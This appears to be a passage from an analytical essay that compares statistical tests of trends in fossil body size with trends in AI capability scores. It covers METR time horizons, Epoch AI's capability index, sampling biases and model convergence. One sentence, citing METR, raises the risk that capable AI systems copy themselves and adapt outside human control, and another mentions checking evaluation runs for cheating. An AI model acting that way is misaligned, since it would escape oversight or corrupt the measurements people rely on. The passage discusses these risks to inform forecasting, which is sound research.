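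The obvious weakness of such a study is that some ancestors may be wrongly identified. Alroy argued that these mistakes push the average difference towards zero and so make the test conservative. To check that his pairs reflected real descent, he matched the younger species with randomly drawn older ones 10,000 times, keeping the time gaps and the magnitude, but not the direction, of the size differences the same as in the real pairs. The younger species was about 2% larger on average in the random pairs, compared with nearly 9% in the real ones. This supports his result, but it also shows that wrong pairs need not average zero, because when species in a fauna are getting larger overall, even an unrelated younger species is likely to be a little larger.

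Palaeontologists still disagree about how far the result extends. Jablonski thinks passive spreading from a lower limit best explains the rise in average size among mammals as a whole, whose most common size is still only about 100 g. He also cites a study of hoofed mammals in Europe and North America that found no overall tendency for lineages to get larger. The two views are partly compatible, since Alroy also found almost no increase in size among small mammals, which make up much of the group.

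Solow and Wang (2008), in *Some Problems With Assessing Cope's Rule*, showed that even when the ancestors are correctly identified, the result of a test based on mean size depends on the scale of measurement. If a descendant is equally likely to be twice or half as heavy as its ancestor, the average change in the logarithm of mass is zero, but the average mass rises by 25%.

A test based on the median avoids that problem, but Solow and Wang found that its result depends on how far apart ancestor and descendant are. In a made-up case, each new species has a 40% chance of gaining 3 units and a 60% chance of losing 1. Only 40% of species are larger than their immediate ancestor, which looks like shrinkage. But 64% are larger than their ancestor two steps back, which looks like growth, because a gain in either step is enough to make them larger.

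The number of pairs also matters. At least six of eight descendants would be larger by chance alone about 14% of the time. A study would need roughly 430 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a tendency as weak as the one in Alroy's mammals. It could detect a strong tendency with far fewer, since five out of five descendants would be larger by chance only about 3% of the time.

### Is a group far from the floor lopsided too?

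McShea's remaining test, the subclade test, needs data from only one point in time. A distribution is skewed to the right when it has a long tail of high values, as body sizes often do. If the skew comes only from a lower limit, the distribution within a subgroup of related species well above that limit should be roughly symmetrical. If the skew comes from a force acting on every lineage, the subgroup's distribution should also be skewed to the right.

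Gould's sixteen coin-tossing walkers started at the wall and bunched up near it, with a tail further out. If they start ten steps from the wall instead, they finish symmetrically, with on average one at step 6, four at 8, six at 10, four at 12 and one at 14. If each walker instead moves outwards one time in four and otherwise stands still, then after four turns 74% are no more than one step from where they began and 5% are three or four steps out. This group has a tail on the right wherever it starts, because all of its movement is outwards.

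Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, turned this test into a measurement of how much of a trend is driven and how much is passive. He divided the skewness of a whole group into a part between its subgroups, a part within them and a part due to their unequal variances. The arithmetic uses the third moment, the average of the cubed distances from the mean, which is positive when the longer tail is on the right:

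third moment of the whole = Σ w(m − M)³ + Σ wt + 3 Σ w(m − M)v

M is the mean of the whole group. For each subgroup, w is its share of the species, m its mean, v its variance and t its third moment around its own mean. The three terms are, in order, the between-subgroup, within-subgroup and unequal-variance parts. Dividing each by the cube of the overall standard deviation gives its contribution to the usual skewness.

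Suppose one subgroup has sizes 9, 10 and 11, and another has 10, 20 and 30. Each subgroup is symmetrical, so the within-subgroup part is zero. Their means, 10 and 20, are equally far from the overall mean of 15, so the between-subgroup part is zero too. Yet the third moment of all six sizes is 495. All of it comes from unequal variance, because the subgroup with the higher mean is also much more varied. Wang regarded this as a new type of passive trend. He applied his method to the body sizes of fossil rodents and to the muscles of brachiopods, which are clam-like sea animals.

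Skewness cannot reveal a pure shift, which is the main limitation of these methods for telling a shift from a spread. Adding 20 to every value, for example, leaves all three parts of the skewness unchanged. The subclade test and Wang's method can help explain why a distribution is lopsided, but they need to be paired with a measure of the median over time.

A subgroup with its own minimum size may be skewed to the right for that reason alone, and a researcher who does not know about the minimum will take the skew as a sign of a driven trend. Results from small subgroups are also unreliable because cubing gives the extremes so much weight. In the example with six sizes, removing the single species at 30 reduces the third moment from 495 to 94.

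### Comparing real histories with simulated ones

Researchers can also simulate undirected change and compare the result with the fossils. Heim, Knope and colleagues (2015), in *Cope’s Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals*, collected the body sizes of 17,208 genera over 542 million years. The mean volume increased 150-fold and the maximum more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of 10. The trend looks passive by the test of the minimum, because the minimum did not rise.

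Stanford News' *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds* describes the simulations, which began with the smaller species of each phylum, one of the main divisions of the animal kingdom. At each step, a species could produce a new species larger or smaller than itself, stay as it was or go extinct. Larger species had an advantage in the active version of the model, while size had no effect on survival in the neutral version. The neutral version could not reproduce the observed rise in mean and maximum size.

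Heim and colleagues attributed most of the increase to differences between classes, the large groups into which biologists divide a phylum, rather than to growth within lineages. Classes that were already large-bodied early on produced more new genera than the others. They had called the pattern a driven trend in the title of a 2014 conference paper, but sorting between groups does not count as one under the narrower definition that Jablonski attributes to McShea. The study therefore rejects neutral drift but does not show that lineages generally tend to grow.

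### What the tests would need from AI data

One floor for AI models is a benchmark's guessing rate, but scores close to it can hide real improvement. On a scale of latent ability such as the ECI, the floor is in practice the weakest model that a developer releases and an evaluator tests. If evaluators stop testing weak models, the minimum rises even if the models haven't improved, just as the minimum recorded size of fossils rises when collectors overlook small ones.

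Developers also keep making small models because they are cheap and can run on a phone. These models can keep the overall minimum score low even as models of every size improve. The test is more informative when applied to models of similar size, using a low quantile, such as the score that 10% of them fall below, instead of the minimum.

The closest thing to an AI model's ancestor is the previous model that the same developer sold for the same purpose, such as the last flagship or the last cheap model. These ancestors are easier to identify than fossil ones because developers announce release dates and usually name their products in series. But a name can stay the same while size and price change, and comparing a model with the one two versions back can give a different result from comparing it with the last one. Some models have a literal ancestor, because developers often build a new model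 by training an existing one further.

Subgroups for the subclade test could be the models of one developer or of one size class. Size classes are probably the better choice because they pool many developers, few of whom have released enough models to estimate skewness reliably. The subgroup's scores would need to be well away from both the guessing level and the maximum. The test would also work better on latent ability than on percentages, since a bounded scale can itself create skew.

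A model in use goes extinct when its developer withdraws it or its users leave, whereas a list of all models ever released never loses any. Retiring weak models raises the median of those in use without improving any that remain. Users benefit if they move to better models, but a forecaster would be wrong to count their move as progress within each line of models. A model whose weights are public may never disappear entirely, since anyone with a copy can keep running it.

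The analogy fails in two places, one of which is descent. In *Full House*, Gould contrasted biological species, which stay separate once they have split, with cultures, which borrow inventions from one another and directly pass on what they have learned. Rocha (1998), in *Where is the Progress?*, objected that species sometimes merge too, as in symbiosis, but agreed that cultural evolution is more directed. AI development is more like cultural evolution. A developer can adopt a rival's published method or train a model on the answers of another company's model, so a new model may have several ancestors. Two product lines that improve together may be sharing one discovery, in which case they are not fully independent pieces of evidence.

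The analogy with evolution also fails because developers aim at higher scores and can withhold a new version that does worse. Most successors would therefore be expected to beat their predecessors under either a shift or a spread. A better test is whether strong lineages of models gain more than weak ones, following Alroy's comparison of each change with the size of the older species. One would plot each successor's gain against its predecessor's score and fit a straight line. A level line means a shift, a rising line means that the leaders are pulling away, and a falling line means that the rest are catching up. For the five lineages that start between 10 and 50, equal gains of 20 give a slope of zero, while gains of 1, 1, 2, 10 and 20 give a slope of 0.47 points for every point of starting score.

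Measurement error tilts this line downwards. If a predecessor's score is too high by luck, its successor's gain looks too small, and vice versa. If a tenth of the variance in the predecessors' scores is error, equal true gains will produce a slope of about −0.1, and the weaker models will seem to be catching up when they are not. Alroy corrected for the same effect in his mammal data. With AI models, one could also test each predecessor twice, using one score for its position on the horizontal axis and the other to calculate the gain.

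## Trend lines drawn through record-setting models

Forecasters of AI progress usually plot the scores of the best models released so far against their release dates and extend a line into the future, rather than comparing models with their predecessors. The two best-known lines come from METR, which uses time horizons, and Epoch AI, which uses the ECI.

### How METR and Epoch AI draw their lines

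METR works in two steps. It first fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the probability that a model completes a task is:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time skilled people need for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes completes 67% of 30-minute tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks.

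METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal multiples, so the slope gives a doubling time. For models from 2019 to early 2025, it was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR is more confident in this slope than in any single model's horizon, because all the models take the same tasks. If the hour-long tasks are unusually easy, every horizon comes out too long, and the line moves up without getting much steeper. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the first step does not use release dates, so the method does not force the horizons to grow exponentially.

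METR tested 12 frontier models and four near-frontier ones for the original paper, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. The paper's discussion of the fit mentions only the 12, so the trend line presumably excludes the other four. METR's fitting rule now also excludes models with horizons above 16 hours, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which uses the same rule in its own projection. The rule avoids unreliable measurements, but it can make the line too flat. For example, if two models with horizons of 10 and 20 hours come out in the same month, the fit includes only the weaker one.

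Epoch AI fits two straight lines to ECI scores. One runs through 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year. The other runs through 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises by 14 points a year. To be included, a model had to outscore only the earlier models of its own kind. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a gap equal to almost nine months of growth on the non-reasoning line.

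In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the scores of frontier models. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 were on the frontier when they came out. The best-fitting line through them rises 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. When Epoch resampled the data, the bent line scored better than a straight one in about 90% of samples on one standard criterion and about 80% on a second that penalises extra parameters more heavily.

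The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning models appeared. This may be an effect of the method, which required the two halves of the line to meet. A sudden jump in September 2024 could therefore only show up as a bend that began earlier.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, kept only the models that no cheaper or earlier model beats. Applied to dates, this rule selects the same kind of records as Epoch's, but applied to cost it can also keep a small model that never held the overall record. For example, if models that cost $1 million, $2 million and $10 million to train score 30, 25 and 60, the rule drops only the second. The line still follows the best model at each cost rather than the typical one.

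### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A curve with more parameters will nearly always fit past data better, even if nothing has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares curves by how well they predict scores that they have not been fitted to. The study uses four metrics:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
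- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools

Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric. The simplest was a straight line. Two others allowed a sudden change, one by using separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, the other by letting a line bend once at a date chosen from the data. The remaining five get steadily steeper, ranging from a line with a slowly growing logarithmic term, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

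For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process. Epoch had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It checked how stable the ranking was by leaving out single models or blocks of days. It treated any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these checks as one of the best.

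Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the two separate lines predicted best. Those lines show a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. But on any one metric, several of the steepening curves also predicted well, so Epoch does not give a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such tight restrictions. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models before the change, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The other three metrics lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

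The two separate lines also look a little more successful than they should, because Epoch decided where to divide the models after the change was visible. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have known that a second line was about to begin. The name "reasoning models" may not identify the cause either. In the same few months, developers also began using more computing power to answer questions and more reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the trend data can't separate their effects.

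### Four ways to choose the models

Epoch repeated the whole comparison with four versions of the data, and its main conclusions held in all of them.

| Version | What it contains | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Models that beat every earlier model | Weaker releases hiding movement at the frontier |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Picking models because of a high score |
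| Daily maximum | The best score so far, repeated for every day | Busy periods counting for more than quiet ones |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line between each record and the next, read off for every day | More frequent releases looking like faster progress |

Epoch and METR usually use the first version. It can include a model partly because of a lucky score and leave out an equally good model with an unlucky one. Named releases avoid this because a flagship enters whether or not it breaks the record. Using named releases can also lower the frontier slightly. In March 2026, for example, GPT-5.4 Pro set an ECI record of 158.6, while GPT-5.4, released the same day, scored 156.5. A series that excludes minor variants would presumably use the lower score.

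The daily maximum gives each day equal weight, but it can make progress seem to speed up when developers just release models more often. Suppose the best model inside the laboratories improves steadily by 12 points a year. The public record is 6 points behind on average if developers release it once a year, but half a point behind if they release it every month. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore add 5.5 points to the average daily maximum with no change in the underlying progress. Interpolation removes this effect by joining the records with sloping lines instead of steps, but it gives most days a score that no released model had.

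None of the four versions includes ordinary models. If every model that neither set a record nor belonged to one of the three companies' main lines had scored 20 points lower, all four series would be the same. The series of named releases comes closest to including weaker models, but a flagship that narrowly misses the record is still far from typical. The agreement between the four versions is good evidence that the frontier accelerated, but it does not show whether the middle of the distribution also did.

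### Why forecasters follow the best models

The main argument for using records is that danger can come from a single model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* opens with the risk that sufficiently capable systems could develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or copy themselves and adapt outside human control. If one available model can do these things, the danger exists even if the median model can't. Many leading developers have also promised to base their safety measures on what their models can do. Forecasting the frontier helps them estimate when they will need the next set of measures.

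New abilities tend to appear in the best models before cheaper ones, so people can use a trend at the frontier to anticipate what ordinary products will later be able to do. Releasing many small models also can't lower the record, though it can lower the median.

Another reason is that testing takes a lot of work. METR runs about 1,000 attempts for each model, and the process typically takes at least one or two weeks, including checks for cheating. With limited staff, it makes sense to start with the models most likely to matter for safety. A high quantile would depend less on one exceptional model, but estimating it requires results from many more models.

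These are good reasons to forecast the best score if the question is when some model will first be able to do something, but they are weaker if the question is what most companies or members of the public will have.

### How reliable are the time horizons?

METR's list is selective. In Epoch AI's table of METR's results, which runs to November 2025, about half of the 33 models had the longest horizon to date when they came out. In the ECI table, only 19 of 230 models set a record. METR's list is also incomplete, with no horizon for GPT-5.5 as of May 2026, although the Pro version of that model had set an ECI record in April.

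The gaps have little effect on the long-run slope. The horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes, so a twofold difference at one end would change the slope by roughly a twelfth at most. A trend fitted only to recent models is much less certain. The original paper had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and it reported little confidence in the faster trend it found for those years.

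METR is also running out of sufficiently long tasks. The current suite has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Excluding very short software actions, 162 tasks remain, and only 96 of those have lengths measured by timing people who completed them, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The lengths of the other 66 are estimates. METR calculated in March 2026 that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

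A few tasks can therefore greatly change the estimated horizons of the newest models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours with the public tasks included and just over seven without them. Nearly all the difference came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the most likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of problem.

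One of the original paper's main authors replied to such criticisms in a post for METR, arguing that task lengths span roughly a factor of 10,000, so errors in individual lengths hardly affect the doubling time. He also considered the long-run slope more important than any model's exact horizon, and a simple calculation supports this. Going from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to a month of work (167 hours) takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. Halving o1's horizon would delay the forecast by only 0.6 years, while making each doubling take twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

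But he accepted an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks lack human timings. If METR consistently overestimates or underestimates their length, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The reply about the long-run slope does not answer this objection, because the errors would mainly affect recent models, which are the ones that can complete long tasks.

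The horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted success curve. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which flattens the logistic curve and can move the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves shorten recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, or about 0.6 of a doubling. METR found that these changes generally stay within its published margins of error, which are wide.

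Errors of this kind affect the strongest models most, so they make the gap between the best model and a typical one harder to measure. Overestimating only the best model's horizon would make the spread appear to widen.

METR's equation may mismeasure the gap because it assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve shared by 26 AI systems, and the curve predicted results on held-out tasks better. They estimate that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. If so, going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

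This could change whether progress looks like a shift or a widening spread. If a typical model's horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 while the leader's grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, the gap between them stays the same in doublings, but the leader has pulled away on Nguyen and Fithian's scale of difficulty. They dispute that equal multiples represent equal gains, but not that the best horizons have grown exponentially.

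Several curves can also describe the growth of the horizons over time. An exponential curve fitted METR's first 12 frontier models well, with an R² of at least 0.96, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exponential, and so does a curve that is only beginning to accelerate. The choice among these curves changes forecasts little over a few months but a great deal over many years. METR's reply cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, in which changing one parameter for how quickly the doublings speed up moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

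### Epoch's forecast and GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI took the data for its latest trend lines on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. The line for reasoning models puts the score at 165.3 on 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for the next record-setting model. Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The forecast was less than 2 points too low, or about six weeks of progress at the line's rate.

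This was an easy test, however, because any record Astra set was very likely to fall within the interval. Claude Fable 5 already held the record at 162.5, so any new record would be above the interval's lower end. To exceed the upper end, Astra would have had to beat Fable 5 by more than 8 points, and the largest step between successive reasoning records had been 6 points, from o1-mini to o1.

A longer forecast is a better test. A straight line through the first seven reasoning records in Epoch's table, ending with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, gives 163.1 for 3 September 2026. This is about 4 points too low after 11 months, still a good result for such a simple method.

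The same method would have failed badly before reasoning models arrived. The five records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rise by only 2.3 points a year. A line through them, extended from June 2024 to September 2026, reaches about 134, some 33 points below Astra. Both calculations use Epoch's latest scores, which differ slightly from those available at the time, but revisions of a few points would not close a 33-point gap. Lines through records seem to work well while the way developers make progress stays the same, but they don't predict changes like the one in 2024.

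METR's original trend line also rose too slowly. Doubling o3's April 2025 horizon of 110 minutes every 207 days gives a best horizon of just under five hours on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured that model's horizon at about 12 hours, or just over seven without the public tasks. The comparison is rough because METR had enlarged its task suite in the meantime and the margins of error are wide.

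The next test of Epoch's line will be GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which tied on the ECI in November 2026. The line gives 168.0 for 12 November, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

### The same records with different medians

Even a perfect forecast of the record would not show whether typical systems had shifted or the spread had widened, as in the toy example with five systems. The record rose by 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026. Epoch's line would have predicted Astra's score equally well whether the median also rose by 17 points or by only 5.

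The records also come from very few developers. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 models on the reasoning line, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. The line could have looked almost the same whether all other developers had stopped improving or had kept pace a few months behind.

A record that rises in a straight line does not by itself show whether typical systems are improving. It does count against undirected change in a fixed number of lineages. If models changed that way, like Gould's coin-tossing walkers, the leader's distance from the start would grow roughly with the square root of time, so getting twice as far would take four times as long. But undirected change can also produce a straight line if the number of lineages keeps multiplying. So can a few well-funded developers who improve their flagships at a steady rate while other developers' models do not improve.

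## The whole range of evaluated and used models

Epoch AI's table of 230 models includes many that never set a record, so it can show whether the middle of the range rose along with the top. The half-yearly figures below are calculated from the dates and scores Epoch AI lists and are not its published results.

| Released | Models | Lowest | Median | Highest | Highest minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
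| January–June 2023 | 23 | 54.3 | 98.2 | 126.2 | 28.0 |
| July–December 2023 | 27 | 62.9 | 107.4 | 121.1 | 13.7 |
| January–June 2024 | 31 | 87.9 | 119.8 | 130.0 | 10.2 |
| July–December 2024 | 31 | 87.3 | 127.5 | 142.7 | 15.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 33 | 127.7 | 139.6 | 147.5 | 7.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 27 | 136.8 | 145.0 | 155.1 | 10.1 |
| January–June 2026 | 41 | 142.4 | 149.4 | 162.5 | 13.1 |
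| 1 July–13 August 2026 | 17 | 145.2 | 155.2 | 161.6 | 6.4 |

From early 2023 to early 2026, the median score rose by 51.2 points and the highest score by 36.3, so the gap between them shrank by 14.9 points. At face value, typical models partly caught up with the best ones.

This result depends heavily on the starting date, because GPT-4 was far ahead in early 2023. It topped the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, while the next longest lead, by o1, lasted just over three months. Apart from the two versions of GPT-4, no model released in that half-year scored above 114.7. If the comparison starts in late 2023, the highest score rises by 41.4 points and the median by 42.0, which is almost a pure shift. If it starts in early 2024, the highest score rises by 32.5 and the median by 29.5, so the gap between them grows by about 3 points.

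A single release date can also change the gap. The table lists the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo under January 2024. Moving it to November would raise the gap for late 2023 from 13.7 to 16.4 points.

### Did the weakest models improve or drop out?

Palaeontologists use the minimum as a simple test for a driven trend. Here, the lowest score rose by 88 points between early 2023 and early 2026, but 40 of those points came in one step, from 87.3 in late 2024 to 127.7 in early 2025.

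A change in which models were included explains this jump better than a sudden improvement in weak models. Of the 112 models from 2023 and 2024, 45 have names that give a size below 20 billion parameters, such as LLaMA-7B, but none of the 118 later models does. Yet developers kept releasing small models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that the number of open models of every size, including those with fewer than 15 billion parameters, had grown on OpenRouter, a service that gives people access to hundreds of models. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member explained that they prioritize frontier models, so coverage of smaller models is "spottier".

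Leaving out the 45 small models raises the median for early 2023 from 98.2 to 108.8. The identity for the following three years then becomes 36.3 = 40.6 − 4.3. About 70% of the apparent catching up was therefore a composition effect. The correction may be incomplete, because models whose names don't include their size, such as PaLM 2-S, remain in the calculation even if they are small.

The rise after 2024 is harder to dismiss because every part of the measured range moved up by at least 9 points between early 2025 and early 2026. The lowest score rose by 14.7 points, the 10th percentile by 12.7, the median by 9.7, the 90th percentile by 12.1, and the highest score by 15.0. This looks like a shift with some widening at the top.

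However, Epoch AI concentrates its testing on models near the frontier, and the score needed to be near the frontier rises with the record. If evaluators tested only models within 20 points of the record, the lowest and median scores in their table would eventually have to rise, even if most of the world's models had stopped improving. The data are consistent with such a limit. No model released since January 2025 was more than 19.2 points below the record on its release day, whereas one from April 2023 was 72 points below.

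The table does show that some models well below the frontier have become very capable. The weakest early-2026 model in the table, Gemma 4 31B, scored 142.4, nearly as high as o1, which set a record of 142.7 in December 2024. This comparison doesn't depend on the units of the scale, but it covers only models that somebody chose to test.

The minimum scores from 2023 are also very uncertain. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a much worse one if both score zero. The lowest score in the table, 54.3 for a version of StableLM, has a 90% interval from 33 to 72.

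### How far behind the record is a new model?

Grouping models by half-year can also exaggerate the gap between the highest score and the median. The highest score tends to come from a model released late in the period, while the median reflects the whole six months. If all developers improved at a steady 14 points a year, the record would rise by 7 points in six months, and this timing difference alone could add about 3.5 points to the gap. At 6 points a year, the slope of Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, it would add only 1.5. Faster progress can therefore look like a wider spread even if the models available on any given day are no further apart.

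Comparing each model with the record on its own release day avoids this problem. A model that sets a record counts as zero points behind.

| Released | Median distance behind the record, all models | Without models named as under 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 26.2 | 12.4 |
| July–December 2023 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| January–June 2024 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2024 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
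| January–June 2025 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| July–December 2025 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 1 July–13 August 2026 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The distance between the record and the median model has varied between about 4 and 9 points since early 2024, with no steady trend. The record rose by more than 30 points over the same period, so the distance would have grown by about that much if the median had not risen too. The models in Epoch AI's table therefore mostly improved together, though the table favors frontier models, which probably makes the distance smaller than it would be among all releases.

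Even where the distance has grown in points, it has shrunk when measured in months of progress. In early 2024, the distance was 7.6 points, or about 15 months of progress at the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year. In early 2026, it was 9.2 points, or about 8 months at the reasoning rate of 14 points a year.

The increase from 4.2 points in late 2025 to 9.2 in early 2026 came almost entirely from outside the three leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The median distance for their models rose only from 3.1 points to 3.5, while for all other developers it rose from 6.2 to 10.0. The other developers also had 23 of the 41 models in the table in early 2026, up from 11 of 27 in late 2025. The overall distance therefore grew both because these developers fell further behind and because they made up more of the table. In July and August 2026, their median distance was back down to 7.7.

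The gap between the highest and median scores overstates how much the spread widened in this episode. It grew from 7.9 points in early 2025 to 13.1 in early 2026, so by that measure widening accounts for about a third of the 15-point rise in the record score. The distance from the median to the 0.9 quantile, which depends less on one or two exceptional models, grew only from 6.0 to 8.4 points.

The fall to 6.4 points in the summer of 2026 is also exaggerated. That group has only 17 models, and going from 41 models to 17 lowers the expected maximum by about 2 points if the standard deviation is 5. The group also covers only six weeks, so the record had less time to rise within the period.

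### What a fixed sampling rule would need

To measure the typical release fairly, an evaluator needs to choose models by a rule that does not depend on how good they are. The evaluator could draw a random sample every six months from a public catalogue of new models, or test every model released by a list of developers chosen in advance. The evaluator would have to keep developers on the list even if they fall behind, and have a rule for adding new ones.

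The evaluator would also need to run the tests itself. Epoch AI collects some of its results from developers' reports and other leaderboards, so a model that attracts no interest may never get the four results it needs to enter the table. The tests should include some easy benchmarks so that weak models don't all score zero.

Such a sample need not be very large. If scores are normally distributed, the standard error of the median is about 1.25 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of models. The standard deviation for Epoch AI's models from 2023 was 14 points. With that standard deviation, the median would have a standard error of about 2.8 points in a random sample of 40 models and about 1.8 points in a sample of 100. With two or three years of data, either sample size would be enough to distinguish a median that rises by 14 points a year from one that stays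 flat.

Even a perfect random sample would mix small and large models, so testing whether models of a given kind are improving also requires comparisons at equal size, compute and price.

### Are the leading models converging?

The AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), has reported for two years that the best models are becoming more alike. Its main evidence comes from the Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank from 11.9% of the score to 5.4% within a year, and the gap between the top two shrank from 4.9% to 0.7%.

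Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models kept narrowing. The top four spanned about 97 points in the previous edition but fewer than 25 in March 2026. Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's had 1,495, Google's had 1,494 and OpenAI's had 1,481.

Percentages are a poor way to express these gaps because the Arena's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut all the percentages without changing the result of a single contest. It is more informative to convert a gap of d points into the stronger model's expected share of wins, using the standard formula for Elo ratings:

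share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 97 points means that the stronger model wins about 64% of the time, and a gap of 22 points means it wins 53% of the time. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model led Google's by 205 points, which corresponds to winning 76% of the time. The models have therefore converged a lot, at least as judged by voters.

The gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models may have narrowed partly because there are more models. If scores follow a normal curve, the expected gap is about a fifth smaller among 200 models than among 50. The observed gap shrank by more than half, so the growing number of models alone is unlikely to explain it. The gap can also shrink when a company enters several similar versions of its best model, because they can fill the top ten with close scores.

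The ECI scores in Epoch AI's table do not show the same convergence. The best models of the four leading developers ranged from 136.2 (Google) to 142.7 (OpenAI) at the end of February 2025, and from 152.1 (xAI) to 158.6 (OpenAI) in mid-March 2026, a span of 6.5 points both times. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the scores could hide a modest widening or narrowing, but a fall of about three quarters, like the Arena's, should have been visible.

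A likely reason for the difference is that the two scales measure different things. Arena visitors bring their own questions, many of which may be easy enough for all the leading models to answer well. The ECI gives more weight to hard benchmarks, on which the leaders can still differ. Developers may also have become better at pleasing Arena voters, a concern Stanford HAI raises, citing the study by Singh and colleagues on private testing. However, Stanford HAI also reports that as little as 3 percentage points separate the top 15 models on each of several tests of tax, mortgage, finance and legal work. Scores on those tests range from 60% to 90%, so a ceiling on scores is unlikely to explain all of the bunching.

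Saturation does help explain another of the AI Index's results. At the end of 2023, the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU and 31.6 on HumanEval. Stanford HAI reports that a year later those leads were 0.3 and 3.7 points. On MMMU, a harder test that combines text and images, the lead fell only from 13.5 points to 8.1. Arena ratings have no ceiling, and the American lead there grew from 5 rating points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026, raising the leader's expected share of wins from 51% to 56%.

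None of these comparisons includes the middle of the range. If the top ten models are getting closer together while hundreds of others fall behind, the AI Index's measures will show convergence. There are signs of this pattern among the best models of the eight developers it plots. Four were within 22 points of one another in March 2026, but Meta's best was 168 points below the leader and had hardly improved since early 2025.

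### The wait for open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another way to measure the distance behind the leaders. On the Arena, the best closed model's lead over the best open one shrank from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, then grew to 49 by March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. Those leads correspond to the closed model winning 73%, 51% and 57% of matchups between the two.

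The table below shows, for each record ECI score set by a closed model, how many months passed before an open-weight model scored at least as high. It combines Epoch AI's ECI scores of September 2026 with a second Epoch AI table that lists whether each model's weights are open.

| Closed record | Score | First open-weight model to match it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
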